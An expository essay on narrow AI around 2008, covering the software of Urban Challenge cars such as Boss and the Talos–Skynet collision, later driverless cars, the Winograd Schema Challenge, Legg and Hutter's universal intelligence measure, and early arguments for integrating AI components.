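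Boss also kept a list of moving objects. Software for each sensor looked for features that might belong to a vehicle, such as the straight edge of a car body, and matched them with objects already on the list. A second stage combined the evidence from all the sensors. If the evidence was good enough, the program represented the object as a rectangle that could move and steer like a car. Otherwise, it represented the object as a moving point. On roads, the program predicted that vehicles would follow their lanes, and at junctions it made a separate prediction for each way a vehicle could go.

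Errors could enter at this stage. *Tartan Racing*, an earlier design paper by Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues (2007), describes how hard braking tipped the sensors towards the ground, and the tracker recorded the reflections as objects that did not exist.

Boss's software had no real concept of a car. It treated anything that had recently moved in a lane or parking area as a vehicle, and everything else as an obstacle. As a result, Boss would wait as long behind a barrel as behind a stopped car.

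### Three layers of planning

The mission layer chose the route. It represented the road network as a set of points joined by links, each with a cost based on driving time, distance and the complexity of the surroundings. It calculated the cheapest route to the next checkpoint from every point on the map, so a new route was immediately available if the car missed a turning. When Boss found a road blocked, the mission layer added a penalty for using that road:

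penalty = *p* × 2<sup>−*a*/*h*</sup>

Here *p* is the starting penalty, *a* is the time since Boss last detected the blockage, and *h* is the time it takes the penalty to halve. Suppose Boss compares routes by driving time alone, *p* is 40 minutes and *h* is 10 minutes. After 20 minutes the penalty has fallen to 10 minutes, and Boss will try the road again if every other route would take over 10 minutes longer. Reducing the penalty over time was useful because the obstruction might have gone.

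The behavioural layer applied the traffic rules. It determined when to change lanes and enter junctions, and kept a gap of one car length for every 10 miles per hour. It then gave the motion layer a short-term goal, such as a point further along the lane.

The motion layer planned how to reach the goal. On a road, it generated a smooth path and a sharper one to each of several points ahead, some on the lane's centre line and some to either side. It scored each path for smoothness, closeness to obstacles and distance from the centre line, and the car followed the best one. A chess program also generates possible moves and scores their results, but a car's surroundings keep changing during the search. Car parks have no lanes to follow, so there the motion layer searched backwards from the parking space through possible positions, directions and speeds.

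### Boss at a four-way stop

At an American four-way stop, drivers go in order of arrival. Boss's software marked out an area around each stop line, reaching about 3 metres back along the lane, and recorded when the front bumper of any vehicle entered it. The software linked each arrival time to the area rather than to an individual car, because the tracker could briefly lose a car and then list it as a new one.

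When two cars arrive at almost the same time, the one on the right goes first. The program allowed for this by subtracting half a second from the arrival time of a car on the right and adding half a second for one on the left. Suppose Boss and three other cars arrive as follows:

| Vehicle | Actual arrival | Adjusted arrival | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car opposite | 6.0 s | 6.0 s | 1 |
| Car on the right | 10.3 s | 9.8 s | 2 |
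| Boss | 10.0 s | 10.0 s | 3 |
| Car on the left | 9.8 s | 10.3 s | 4 |

Boss lets the first two cars go and checks that the junction is clear. The mission layer has already chosen the exit, and the behavioural layer now gives the motion layer a goal on the far side. The motion layer plans a path along a "virtual lane", which joins the end of Boss's lane to the start of the next one. If a vehicle is blocking the exit, Boss waits 15 seconds and then looks for another route. If there is none, it tries to drive around the vehicle.

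Before crossing a lane where traffic had no stop sign, Boss needed a long enough gap between cars. The required gap was the time to cross plus allowances for system delays and a safe spacing between vehicles. If these were 5, 0.5 and 1 seconds, Boss would need 6.5 seconds. A car 80 metres away travelling at 13 metres per second (about 30 miles per hour) would arrive in 6.2 seconds, so Boss would wait. The gap also had to stay at least as long as required for a full second, in case the tracker had briefly lost a car.

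Junior's software handled four-way stops more simply, without needing to sort arrival times. It recorded which other stop lines had a vehicle waiting when Junior arrived, then waited until those vehicles had gone or a time limit had passed.

### Recovering from errors

Boss's programmers assumed that parts of its software would sometimes fail. If the motion layer could not find a path along a road, the behavioural layer set goals 20, 30 and 40 metres ahead, and then one 10 metres behind to give the sensors a different view. If all of these failed twice, it tried a U-turn. The attempts became riskier as the failures mounted. As a last resort, if Boss had moved less than a metre in five minutes, the software chose a nearby goal partly at random. In *Autonomous Driving in Traffic*, Urmson, Baker and colleagues (2009) regard the safe handling of abnormal situations and system glitches as essential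 to the car's success.

Boss needed these routines in both a qualifying test and the final. In the test, it backed off a kerb and raised a cloud of dust, which the software recorded as a solid obstacle. The obstacle stayed on record because the dust had risen at the edge of the sensors' blind spot, where the program did not clear old obstacles. Boss turned its wheels back and forth for about a minute before it got free. In the final, Boss stopped behind a car at a junction. After the car left, a bug kept it on the list of obstacles, so the software could find no way forward. Boss eventually turned round and drove an extra 1.7 miles.

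Recovery was often slow. Urmson and colleagues estimated that if Boss could have asked a person for help on three occasions, it would have finished about 15 minutes sooner, and its software could have been much simpler.

### The MIT–Cornell collision

Four and a half hours into the race, MIT's Talos and Cornell's Skynet collided at low speed. Both cars had only minor scrapes and finished the race. The two teams compared their records and traced the accident to several weaknesses in each car.

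Skynet had to make a sharp turn beside concrete barriers. Its software drew the lane by joining points on the map with straight lines. This cut off part of the real lane at the corner, and the barriers filled much of the rest. Small measurement errors then made the turn look impossible. Skynet stopped and started, backed away from an obstacle that did not exist, and entered a recovery mode that allowed it to leave its lane.

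Talos, MIT's car, came up behind Skynet and its DARPA escort and should have queued. A bug had made the lane in Talos's software about 3 metres too wide, so Talos drove round the escort and then started to pass Skynet. MIT had programmed Talos to treat anything slower than 3 metres per second as stationary, because stationary objects can seem to move when a car's sensors view them from a changing angle. Skynet moved off at about 1.5 metres per second, so Talos's software did not predict that Skynet would keep moving, and Talos turned across its path. Skynet's software ignored Talos because Talos was outside the lane Skynet had drawn. Skynet's sideways lasers could not measure speed, and it began tracking Talos as a moving object only one second before the impact.

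The widened lane was a simple bug, but Fletcher and colleagues attribute the other causes to difficult trade-offs. MIT's software had originally tried to identify vehicles. In a test that June, it briefly lost track of a waiting car and then treated it as a new arrival, so Talos went out of turn. The team responded by dropping the vehicle category and classifying objects only as moving or stationary. This worked well in most of the race, but the software could no longer represent a stationary car that might be about to move.

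People usually allow for the possibility that a stopped car will start moving. Earlier in the race, a DARPA driver had mounted the kerb rather than pass in front of Skynet while it was paused. Some of the human drivers, unable to make eye contact with the robots, watched the robots' front wheels for a sign of what they would do next.

Urmson and colleagues mention only one collision between vehicles in the race. Fletcher and colleagues list two, because Talos had also hit a robot named Caroline about an hour and a half earlier. Talos's software had classified Caroline as stationary too, although Caroline was moving slowly forward.

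### A combination built for one job

Boss was truly integrated, since its modules did more than pass results down a chain. The tracker used the road map to reject false vehicle detections. The behavioural layer turned the sensor pods towards the traffic it needed to measure. When the motion layer could not reach a goal, it reported the failure, and the behavioural layer set another goal.

But people had designed each of these connections for driving. For example, the tracker reported whether each object was moving and whether it had moved recently, so that the program could distinguish a car waiting in a queue from one parked at the roadside. For Boss to handle traffic lights, the team would have had to build a detector, add the lights to the map and write new rules for junctions. Boss could not have made these changes itself, and combining its modules gave it no ability outside driving.

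The connections could also spread mistakes. Before one qualifying test, the team drew some lanes slightly wrong on Boss's map. The tracker used these lanes to predict where other cars would go, although the error did not affect how Boss found its own position. The tracker predicted that other cars would enter Boss's lane, and Boss stopped for about 20 seconds.

The team checked for such problems with a book of more than 250 driving situations and more than 1,800 miles of autonomous driving. Urmson and colleagues warned that a car could pass all the planned tests and still fail in a more varied world. They knew of no formal method that could prove a car's behaviour correct even among stationary objects, let alone in traffic.

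*Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (Campbell, How and Murray, 2010) reviews the competition and the long-term research that remained. The planning outline by Campbell, Egerstedt and colleagues, in *PTRS-A paper*, lists six problems: systems integration, prediction and trust, interactions between agents, learning, scaling up, and verification and validation. People who had built these cars thus did not consider integration solved even for a single task, and a system meant for many tasks would face a harder version of the problem.

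### Driverless cars in 2026

Later development built on the same designs. In 2011, *Towards Fully Autonomous Driving*, by Levinson, Askeland and colleagues, still described Junior's software as separate systems for perception, localisation, planning and control. By then Google had hired several leading members of the Carnegie Mellon and Stanford teams, including Chris Urmson and Michael Montemerlo, for the project that later became Waymo.

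Waymo's cars now give more than half a million rides a week on city streets without a driver, as Fortune reported in November 2026 in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* The company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, about five million times the length of the 2007 race, and found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. The comparison is Waymo's own and depends partly on which human drivers count as comparable, but the difference is large.

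Unusual situations still cause trouble for self-driving cars. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, and it paused driverless freeway rides across the country. At the end of the month Carscoops reported, in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, that the company still had no fix for one of the two faults behind the recalls. Urmson and colleagues pointed out in 2008 that drivers sometimes need to interpret other people's signals because the normal rules of the road do not apply.

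Driving software has moved away from modules with hand-written connections, at some companies further than at others. In early 2024 Tesla began giving customers a version of its driver-assistance software in which a single neural network, trained on millions of video clips, handled city streets and replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code. The network learns to turn camera images into driving commands, so engineers no longer have to specify what a tracker should report to a planner. However, the cause of a mistake is harder to find in such a network than in the MIT and Cornell cars, whose teams could trace their collision module by module.

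Waymo combines the two approaches. In December 2025 it described a large model with distinct parts for combining sensor data, interpreting unusual scenes and predicting what other road users will do. Waymo trains the parts together, so they can learn what information to exchange, but the model also produces explicit descriptions of objects and roads that engineers can inspect. A separate layer checks the planned path before the car follows it. The part that interprets unusual scenes draws on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle beside an open lane, where the car has room to pass but may do better to turn round.

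## The argument that specialised systems did not understand

Boss could drive through traffic, yet it would wait as long behind a barrel as behind a stopped car. Critics of narrow AI took behaviour like this as a sign that such systems did not understand what they were doing. The charge combined four claims:

- Their skills did not transfer to other tasks.
- They failed on inputs that their makers had not expected.
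- They lacked common-sense knowledge, the everyday facts and expectations people rely on without stating them.
- They manipulated symbols that had no meaning for them.

Researchers can directly measure how well a system transfers to new tasks and how often it fails on unexpected inputs. They can also test for common-sense knowledge, although a program may reach the right answer without it. The claim that a machine does not understand meaning is largely philosophical, because it could be true however well the machine performed.

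### Transfer and unexpected inputs

To measure transfer, researchers train a system on one task and compare how fast it learns a second task with how fast an untrained copy does. They could not make this comparison with most systems of 2008, because the trained system could not attempt the second task at all. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, point out that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

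The same was true of IBM's Watson, which beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in early 2011. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) notes that using Watson's technology for insurance or a call centre would require substantial reprogramming and people to score new data. The paper compares this to performing brain surgery on a person before each new kind of task.

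Human expertise is also narrower than it looks. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players chess positions for a few seconds. Masters remembered positions from real games far better than beginners did, but had almost no advantage when the pieces were placed at random. Much of their skill was knowledge of chess. Still, a chess master can learn to drive or translate, which no chess program could do.

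Specialised systems also coped badly with unexpected inputs. Adding a few irrelevant words to a spam message could get it past a filter, and translation systems did much worse on web forums than on news. Brittleness is a matter of degree, since people also do worse in unfamiliar conditions, but people seldom fail so suddenly.

Some failures were also mistakes that people would hardly ever make. In the *Jeopardy!* match, a clue in the category "US Cities" described a city whose two largest airports are named after a hero and a battle of the Second World War. The answer was Chicago, but Watson answered Toronto. It had learned from past games to give category titles little weight, because they often only hint at the kind of answer wanted.

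### The pen, the box and the brother on television

In the summer of 2008, Douglas Lenat of Cycorp published *The Voice of the Turtle*, an article about what had held AI back. He argued that programs could not understand ordinary language without a large store of everyday knowledge, and illustrated this with short sentences that people understand easily.

One pair was "The pen is in the box" and "The box is in the pen". The example goes back to the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who used it in 1960 to argue that fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible. "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure for a small child or for animals, and French has a different word for each. Most readers take the pen in the box to be a writing tool and the pen around the box to be an enclosure. To reach these readings by reasoning, a program would need to know three things that the sentences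 don't state: a container has to be larger than its contents, a writing pen is thinner than almost any box, and an enclosure has room for a box.

A statistical translator might get the second sentence right anyway. In English text, "in the pen" may well refer to animals more often than to writing tools. But a program that relied on this pattern would mistranslate "the ink in the pen".

Another of Lenat's examples was a sentence about seeing one's brother skiing on television. Grammatically, it could mean that the brother was skiing on top of the television set, as he might ski on a glacier. People reject this reading without noticing, because they know that skiing takes a long slope and that a television set is small. They also know that a television shows events happening elsewhere, so the brother was probably outdoors in the cold, and he couldn't see the speaker. A program could choose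 the right reading and still be unable to answer a simple question about it, such as whether the brother could have waved back.

Lenat proposed to solve this by writing down millions of such facts, and his company's Cyc project was the largest attempt to do so. Others wanted a way to test whether a program had the knowledge, however it had acquired it.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made of sentences much like Lenat's. It takes its name from an example in Terry Winograd's doctoral thesis of 1972:

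*The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence.*

In the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" refers to the councilmen. If "advocated" replaces "feared", "they" refers to the demonstrators. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences like this, identical except for a word or two that changes what a pronoun refers to. In Levesque's best-known schema, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too large or too small, and "it" refers to the trophy in the first version and the suitcase in the second.

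The pairing keeps some simple tricks from working. A program that always picks the noun nearest the pronoun, for example, will choose the same noun in both sentences, so it will be right once and wrong once. A program can do better than chance only by using a clue that depends on the changed word.

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) explains the other rules. The meanings of single words must not settle the answer. A schema about women who stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant or carcinogenic breaks this rule, since pills cannot be pregnant. The answer also should not follow from which words often occur together, which rules out a sentence about a racing car passing a school bus because "it" was going so fast. Both sentences in a schema must also sound natural.

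Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the schemas, managed about three an hour. The standard collection has only 285 sentences, and researchers often use the first 273. The test uses one sentence from each pair, so random guessing scores about 50 per cent. People score about 95 per cent.

For several years programs did little better than guessing. At the only formal competition, in 2016, the best of six systems scored 58 per cent on 60 similar pronoun problems. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance result on the original schemas, 57.1 per cent, to 2018. Kocijan and colleagues reached 72.5 per cent in May 2019, and another team reached 90.1 per cent that November.

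The successful systems were neural language models trained to predict missing words in large amounts of text. The simplest method replaces the pronoun with each candidate and compares the probabilities of the resulting sentences. If the model assigns a higher probability to "the trophy is too large" than to "the suitcase is too large" at the end of the sentence, the answer is "the trophy". The 90.1 per cent system had also been trained on WinoGrande, a collection of about 44,000 similar problems, mostly written by paid online workers.

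Critics questioned what these scores meant. Paul Trichelair and colleagues had found in 2018 that 37 of the 273 sentences broke the rule about associated words. In one, a tree falls through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People repair roofs much more often than trees, so a program can choose "roof" without working out what happened.

In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues gave three reasons to doubt the progress: lax scoring, remaining flaws in the sentences, and models learning relevant answers from their training data. Scoring each sentence separately was lax because a program that ignores the changed word still gets half the sentences right. The same program scores zero if it has to answer both sentences of a pair correctly to earn a point. When Elazar and colleagues corrected for all three problems, the models' results fell sharply.

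Kocijan and colleagues point out that this criticism applied to models trained specially for the task. OpenAI's GPT-3 had scored 88.3 per cent in 2020 without such training. OpenAI found that 132 of the schemas were in GPT-3's training text in some form, but the score dropped by less than three points when OpenAI left out suspect sentences, so memorising the answers seems to explain little of the result.

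The test's supporters, including Davis, concluded that it had failed. They wrote that it was easy for people and easy to mark, but was not an adequate test of common-sense reasoning. They had assumed that a machine would need everyday knowledge to interpret the pronouns because people use it to do so. Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that clever engineers would find ways to solve this one kind of problem without making progress on the larger one. Another researcher, Charles Ortiz, suggested making programs explain their answers, but no one had a reliable way to mark explanations.

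These criticisms show that a high score was weak evidence of common sense, but not that the models lacked it. A model that has learned from billions of sentences which objects fit inside others may have acquired some of the knowledge Lenat wanted to write down, though in a form that is harder to inspect. To find out how much, researchers would have to test whether the model can use the same knowledge in other tasks, such as planning how to load a van.

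### Symbols without meaning

A program could pass any such test and Searle would still deny that it understood. Many critics of his Chinese room argument answer that the man following the rules is only one component, and that the whole system, including the rule books, understands Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rules and leave the room, and that he would then contain the whole system but still not understand Chinese. His critics do not accept this, because the system he has memorised could understand Chinese even if he does not.

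Other critics proposed putting the program in a robot, so that its symbol for a hamburger would have some connection with real hamburgers. Searle thought that cameras would only give the program more symbols. Real obstacles caused Boss's records of obstacles, and its decisions moved a real car, but few people would say that it understood traffic. So a connection with the world is probably not enough for understanding, even if it is necessary.

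The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a more practical objection in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that people handle most situations with skills they acquire by having bodies and living among others, and that they usually notice what matters without consulting a list of facts. A driver who sees a ball roll into the road expects a child to follow and ignores the ball's colour. A program with a million stored facts has to find the few that are relevant. If it uses rules to find them, it needs more rules to determine when those rules apply, and so on without end.

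Unlike Searle's argument, Dreyfus's has consequences that researchers can check. If he was right, programs made of explicit facts and rules should get harder to extend as they cover more of everyday life. Narrow systems largely avoided the problem because their makers decided in advance what was relevant. Boss's designers, for example, chose which properties of an object the tracker would report. The objection is weaker against programs that learn from examples what is relevant, although Dreyfus doubted that these would generalise as people do.

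Legg and Hutter considered only performance. They argued that a broad enough test will detect any difference understanding makes to what a machine can do, and that people who want capable machines need not care about understanding if it makes no difference.

Legg and Hutter made a similar reply to an argument by the philosopher Ned Block, who had imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a table. If a questioner makes 20 remarks and has 1,000 sensible choices each time, the table would need 1,000<sup>20</sup>, or 10<sup>60</sup>, entries for the complete conversations alone. Nobody could build such a machine, but Block argued that it would talk sensibly without any intelligence. Legg and Hutter replied that a machine able to solve a huge range of problems would be just as useful whether it used a table or a clever algorithm. The two sides agree about what the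 machine would do and disagree about whether to call it intelligent, so no experiment can settle the dispute.

### Conversation, text and jobs as tests

Anyone who defines intelligence by performance has to decide which performance to measure. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed conversation. If people exchanging typed messages with a machine cannot reliably tell it from a person, he argued, they should accept that it is intelligent. Legg and Hutter object that this tests resemblance to people. To pass, a machine would have to hide its speed at arithmetic and perhaps fake typing errors. In one contest a judge mistook a human participant for a machine because "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare".

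Intelligence tests designed for people have a different weakness. A machine could earn a respectable score with separate programs for number sequences, shapes and word analogies, and be useless at everything else. As Davis explains in a chapter for the OECD, the designers of such tests assume that everyone who takes them shares the basic features of human intelligence.

Legg and Hutter also discuss Matthew Mahoney's proposal to test machines by how well they compress text. As with compression-based spam filters, better predictions mean fewer bits. The best programs needed about 1.5 bits for each character of English, while people could predict text well enough to need only about 1 bit. People did better partly because they know about the world. For example, knowing the sizes of pens and boxes helps someone predict the text of a story about them. Legg and Hutter doubted that a good compressor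 would easily turn into a general-purpose AI, but predicting text later became the main training task for language models.

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of AI's early leaders, proposed an employment test that would measure progress towards human-level AI by the fraction of human jobs that machines could do acceptably. He expected colleagues to protest that the test was far too difficult, and answered, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?" Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reproduces his sample from an American list of more than 1,500 job classifications. The sample includes dishwasher, paralegal, roofer's helper, tour guide, and marriage and family counsellor.

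He later specified that machines only had to be able to do the jobs, whether or not employers used them. *What is AGI?* (2013), published by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, favours the employment test but concedes that the test is a little unfair, since no single person could qualify for every job on a long list.

The test measures how much work machines can do, which is not quite the same as how general they are. A set of 1,500 machines, each built for a different one of the 1,500 jobs, would score 100 per cent even if none of them could learn a new job. Nilsson was aware of this, and Adams and colleagues quote him arguing against special-purpose systems and for a single kind of system that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs.

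### A formula for universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that did not depend on human jobs or human conversation. They condensed the many existing definitions into one: intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions. An environment is whatever it interacts with, such as a game, and after each action it returns an observation and a reward. Their formula is

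Υ(*π*) = Σ 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> *V*(*μ*, *π*)

The symbols have these meanings:

- *π* is the agent and *μ* is one environment.
- *V*(*μ*, *π*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- *K*(*μ*) is the complexity of the environment, defined as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> is the weight of the environment, which halves with each extra bit of complexity.
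- Σ means adding up the results for every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- Υ(*π*), the sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights favour simple environments because Legg and Hutter regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. If *k* is the position in the sequence, the formula 2*k*<sup>4</sup> − 20*k*<sup>3</sup> + 70*k*<sup>2</sup> − 98*k* + 48 gives the same first four numbers, but its fifth is 58. On an intelligence test, 58 would be wrong because the rule behind it is needlessly complicated.

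Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits. A specialist gets the full reward in the most complex one and nothing in the others, while a generalist gets half the reward everywhere:

| Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 bits | 0.125 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5 bits | 0.03125 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Weighted total** | | **0.031** | **0.203** |

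The generalist scores more than six times as high, although it is only half as good at the specialist's task. Legg and Hutter similarly conclude that Deep Blue would have very low universal intelligence. They rate Deep Blue below a very simple program that records which action has earned the most reward after each observation and repeats that action 90 per cent of the time. The program would be hopeless at chess, but it could learn something in many environments.

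The main practical objection is that no program can calculate *K* for every environment. One can find a short description, but there is no general way to prove that it is the shortest. Legg and Hutter presented the formula as a definition rather than a usable test. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) later estimated the formula's value for learning programs by running them in a large sample of randomly generated environments.

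The result also depends on the reference machine, the computer or programming language used to write the descriptions. If the specialist's environment took 2 bits to describe in another language and the environment that had been simplest took 5, the specialist would score 0.25 and the generalist would still score 0.203, reversing their ranking. Switching languages can change the complexity of any environment by no more than a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. But a difference of only three bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of eight. Legg and Hutter expected the choice among simple languages to matter little for highly capable agents, but admitted that they had no elegant solution.

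*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports defining intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation, to weight those environments. Legg and Hutter suggest that the human brain, much of which processes information from the senses, may be too specialised to score much better than some learning algorithms on their own measure.

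### The AI effect

Some defenders of specialised AI replied, like the Slashdot commenters of 2008, that critics kept changing the standard, so a problem no longer counted as AI once it was solved. This tendency is known as the AI effect. The computer scientist Larry Tesler summed it up by defining intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet.

Chess is the usual example. MIRI quotes Allen Newell and colleagues, who wrote in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". As late as 1976, the mathematician I. J. Good thought that a chess program of grandmaster strength would bring machines very close to surpassing human intelligence. Many people later dismissed Deep Blue's victory as mere calculation.

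Newell and colleagues had added that a machine might play excellent chess by a trick as different from human thought as a wheel is from a leg, and so reveal little about the mind. They saw no such trick in prospect, but fast search turned out to be one, so it was reasonable to think less of chess as a test.

The complaint is fairer against critics who never say in advance what would convince them. Supporters of the Winograd schemas did name a test in advance, and changed their minds about it only after machines had passed. They gave reasons specific enough for others to check, but anyone who had accepted the test in 2011 could fairly call this the AI effect too.

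### Data in place of written knowledge

In March 2009 the Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira gave a different answer to Lenat in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*. They argued that language was probably too messy to describe with neat formulas like those of physics, and that researchers should instead learn from very large collections of text. They thought speech recognition and translation had advanced furthest because people transcribe and translate every day for their own purposes, which leaves plenty of examples to learn from. They also thought that simple models with a lot of data usually beat elaborate models with less.

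The argument was partly about the Semantic Web, a plan to have people label web pages with their meaning in a form that computers could use. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), a summary on a machine-learning blog, reports the Google team's view that this labelling would cost too much and that programs should learn the meanings instead. A critic quoted by SmartData Collective replied that Google owed its success to the links between web pages, which were structure that people had added by hand.

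One of the Winograd sentences shows how data can replace knowledge. Joe has sold his house and bought another nearby, and on Thursday he will be moving out of "it". A person knows that "it" is the old house, because people move out of a house they have sold. Kocijan and colleagues found that a Google search reported 481,000 results for "moving out of his old house" and 2 for "moving out of his new house", so a program could get the answer by comparing the counts.

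Counting short phrases doesn't help with the trophy and the suitcase, because either could be too large. In 2009, data could replace everyday knowledge mainly where that knowledge affected which words appeared close together. The language models that later solved the trophy sentence also learned from text, as Halevy and colleagues had recommended, but they needed to use context much better than the n-gram models of the time did.

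### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that it was fairly easy to make computers play checkers or do intelligence tests as well as adults, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move around. He attributed the difference to evolution. Animals have been improving at seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so these abilities are highly developed and people use them without effort. Abstract reasoning is recent, and it seems difficult because people are not very good at it.

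In his April lecture *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, Nilsson (2008) showed a chart with the same pattern, credited to his colleague Peter Hart. It placed AI at the level of a 40-year-old medical diagnostician in 1970 and a 20-year-old hot-rod driver in 2005. The next point was a ten-year-old child, with question marks for the date.

The paradox fits chess and driving well. It fits language less well, because language evolved recently, yet programs had great trouble with it. Chess also has a simpler explanation. Its rules and positions are exact, so a program never has to work out what is on the board. Both explanations imply that beating a world champion was little evidence of how soon a machine would match a child.

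In the same lecture, Nilsson went through game playing, speech recognition, self-driving vehicles and expert judgement, and asked whether some combination of these skills would add up to human-level AI. He left the question open and said that little work was being done towards that goal.

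## Why combining specialised systems was hard

Several prominent researchers had argued before 2008 that AI most needed to combine its separate skills. They thought intelligence came from many abilities working together, and that the field had neglected the problem of joining them. Some obstacles were practical, such as programs written in different programming languages, but others would have remained even if all the programs had shared a language.

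### The case for integration

In 2005 Ronald Brachman gave the presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). In the published version, *(AA)AI More than the Sum of Its Parts* (Brachman, 2006), he argued that intelligence depends on many components that are not intelligent alone but produce intelligent behaviour together. If so, the field misses something essential when one group studies vision and another studies planning but nobody studies how the two affect each other. He wrote that a "centrifugal force" left no place for such work. He called for large projects, grand challenges and more attention to architecture, meaning the choice of a system's parts and how they interact.

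The systems of the time support part of Brachman's argument. Boss combined a tracker that could not drive with a route planner that could not detect a car. But nobody had built a generally intelligent system, so the idea that some larger combination would be one was an inference from people and animals. Brachman also had an institutional interest in keeping the field united, and he acknowledged that a field of separate specialities has less use for a general society.

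Bobrow (2005), in *AAAI*, called getting components to interact in larger systems the most important challenge facing AI. Mackworth (2005), in *The Coevolution of AI and AAAI*, recalled that the young field had fought off rivals such as neural networks and even probability theory. He thought architecture and integration had become central now that the field accepted a full set of tools. AI Magazine's special issue of June, *Vol. 27 No. 2* (2006), carried seven articles on reaching human-level intelligence through integrated systems. One subject was cognitive architectures, which are fixed frameworks of memories, representations and control meant to support all of a single agent's mental abilities.

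In *How to Put the Pieces of AI Together Again*, Sloman (2006) was unsure whether results from AI's specialised fields could be combined in a human-like system at all. He proposed working backwards from detailed scenarios of what such a system should be able to do. Researchers would work out which abilities each scenario required and arrange them as milestones, which people could accept even if they disagreed about methods.

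### Thórisson on components and couplings

Thórisson (2007) argued in *Integrated A.I. systems* that studying the parts separately might produce wrong theories as well as incomplete ones. His reason concerned the connections between components, which he called couplings. A coupling is tight if a change in one component closely determines a change in the other, and rich if a lot of information passes between them. A car's steering wheel is tightly coupled to its front wheels, but the coupling is simple because a single angle describes it.

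When components are tightly and richly coupled, nobody can predict what one will do without knowing something about the others. Thórisson held that a mind contains many such couplings, so a model of one small part would be incorrect. He didn't establish how many of the mind's parts are coupled this way. Lippmann's comparison of human and machine listeners suggests that some are not, since people recognise nonsense syllables very accurately without help from meaning.

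Another obstacle, according to Thórisson, was that students wrote much of the field's software for their theses and left little documentation. The next student either rewrote the program, usually less well, or worked without it. Thórisson estimated that this slowed research by a factor of ten or more, but he gave no measurements.

Thórisson's remedies included a common message format, OpenAIR, and a software platform built around it. Five master's students used the platform to build a virtual character that users could see in a real room through special glasses. They finished in nine weeks, with an estimated two person-months of work. The result suggests that better tools can save a lot of labour. However, Thórisson compared OpenAIR to a postal service, and said that ensuring messages had the same meaning in every module would be far more difficult.

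### Different representations

Specialised systems represented information in incompatible ways. A speech recogniser assigned probabilities to sequences of words, while a general game player received each game's rules as logical statements. A neural network turned its input into vectors, lists of numbers that usually had no labels a person or another program could read.

Two modules could be hard to combine even when both produced numbers. A phrase-based translation system scored its output with a weighted sum, not a probability. A naive Bayes spam filter did produce probabilities, but they were too close to 0 or 1, so if another program multiplied them by its own more moderate estimates, the filter's would usually determine the result.

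Logic and probability were especially hard to reconcile. Suppose a robot's camera module gives odds of 4 to 1 that a ball is larger than the bag it is in, while its logic module contains the rule that a container is larger than its contents. If the logic module accepts the camera's report as a fact, it has a contradiction, and in standard logic any conclusion follows from a contradiction. If it rejects every report that conflicts with a rule, the robot can never discover that a rule has exceptions.

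Domingos, in *What’s Missing in AI*, proposed a common language called Markov logic, in which each rule has a weight. The probability of a possible situation *x* is

P(*x*) = exp(*w*<sub>1</sub>*n*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*n*<sub>2</sub> + …) / *Z*

Here exp means *e* to the power of the sum in brackets, *w*<sub>1</sub> is the weight of the first rule, and *n*<sub>1</sub> is the number of cases in which that rule holds in situation *x*. *Z* makes the probabilities of all the situations add up to 1. Breaking a rule makes a situation less probable but not impossible.

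In the ball example, suppose the rule about containers has a weight of 3. The camera's odds of 4 to 1 that the ball is larger correspond to a weight of 1.39, because exp(1.39) is about 4. The rule favours the ball being smaller by a factor of exp(3), or about 20. The probability that the ball is larger is therefore 4 / (4 + 20), or 17 per cent. By the program's calculation, the camera is probably wrong, though stronger evidence from it could change that conclusion.

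### Forty-five connections or ten

Domingos also wanted a common language because it would reduce the number of connections between modules. If researchers connect every module directly to every other, *n* modules need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 connections. Ten modules need 45, and an eleventh adds ten more. If each module connects only to the common language, ten modules need ten connections and an eleventh adds one.

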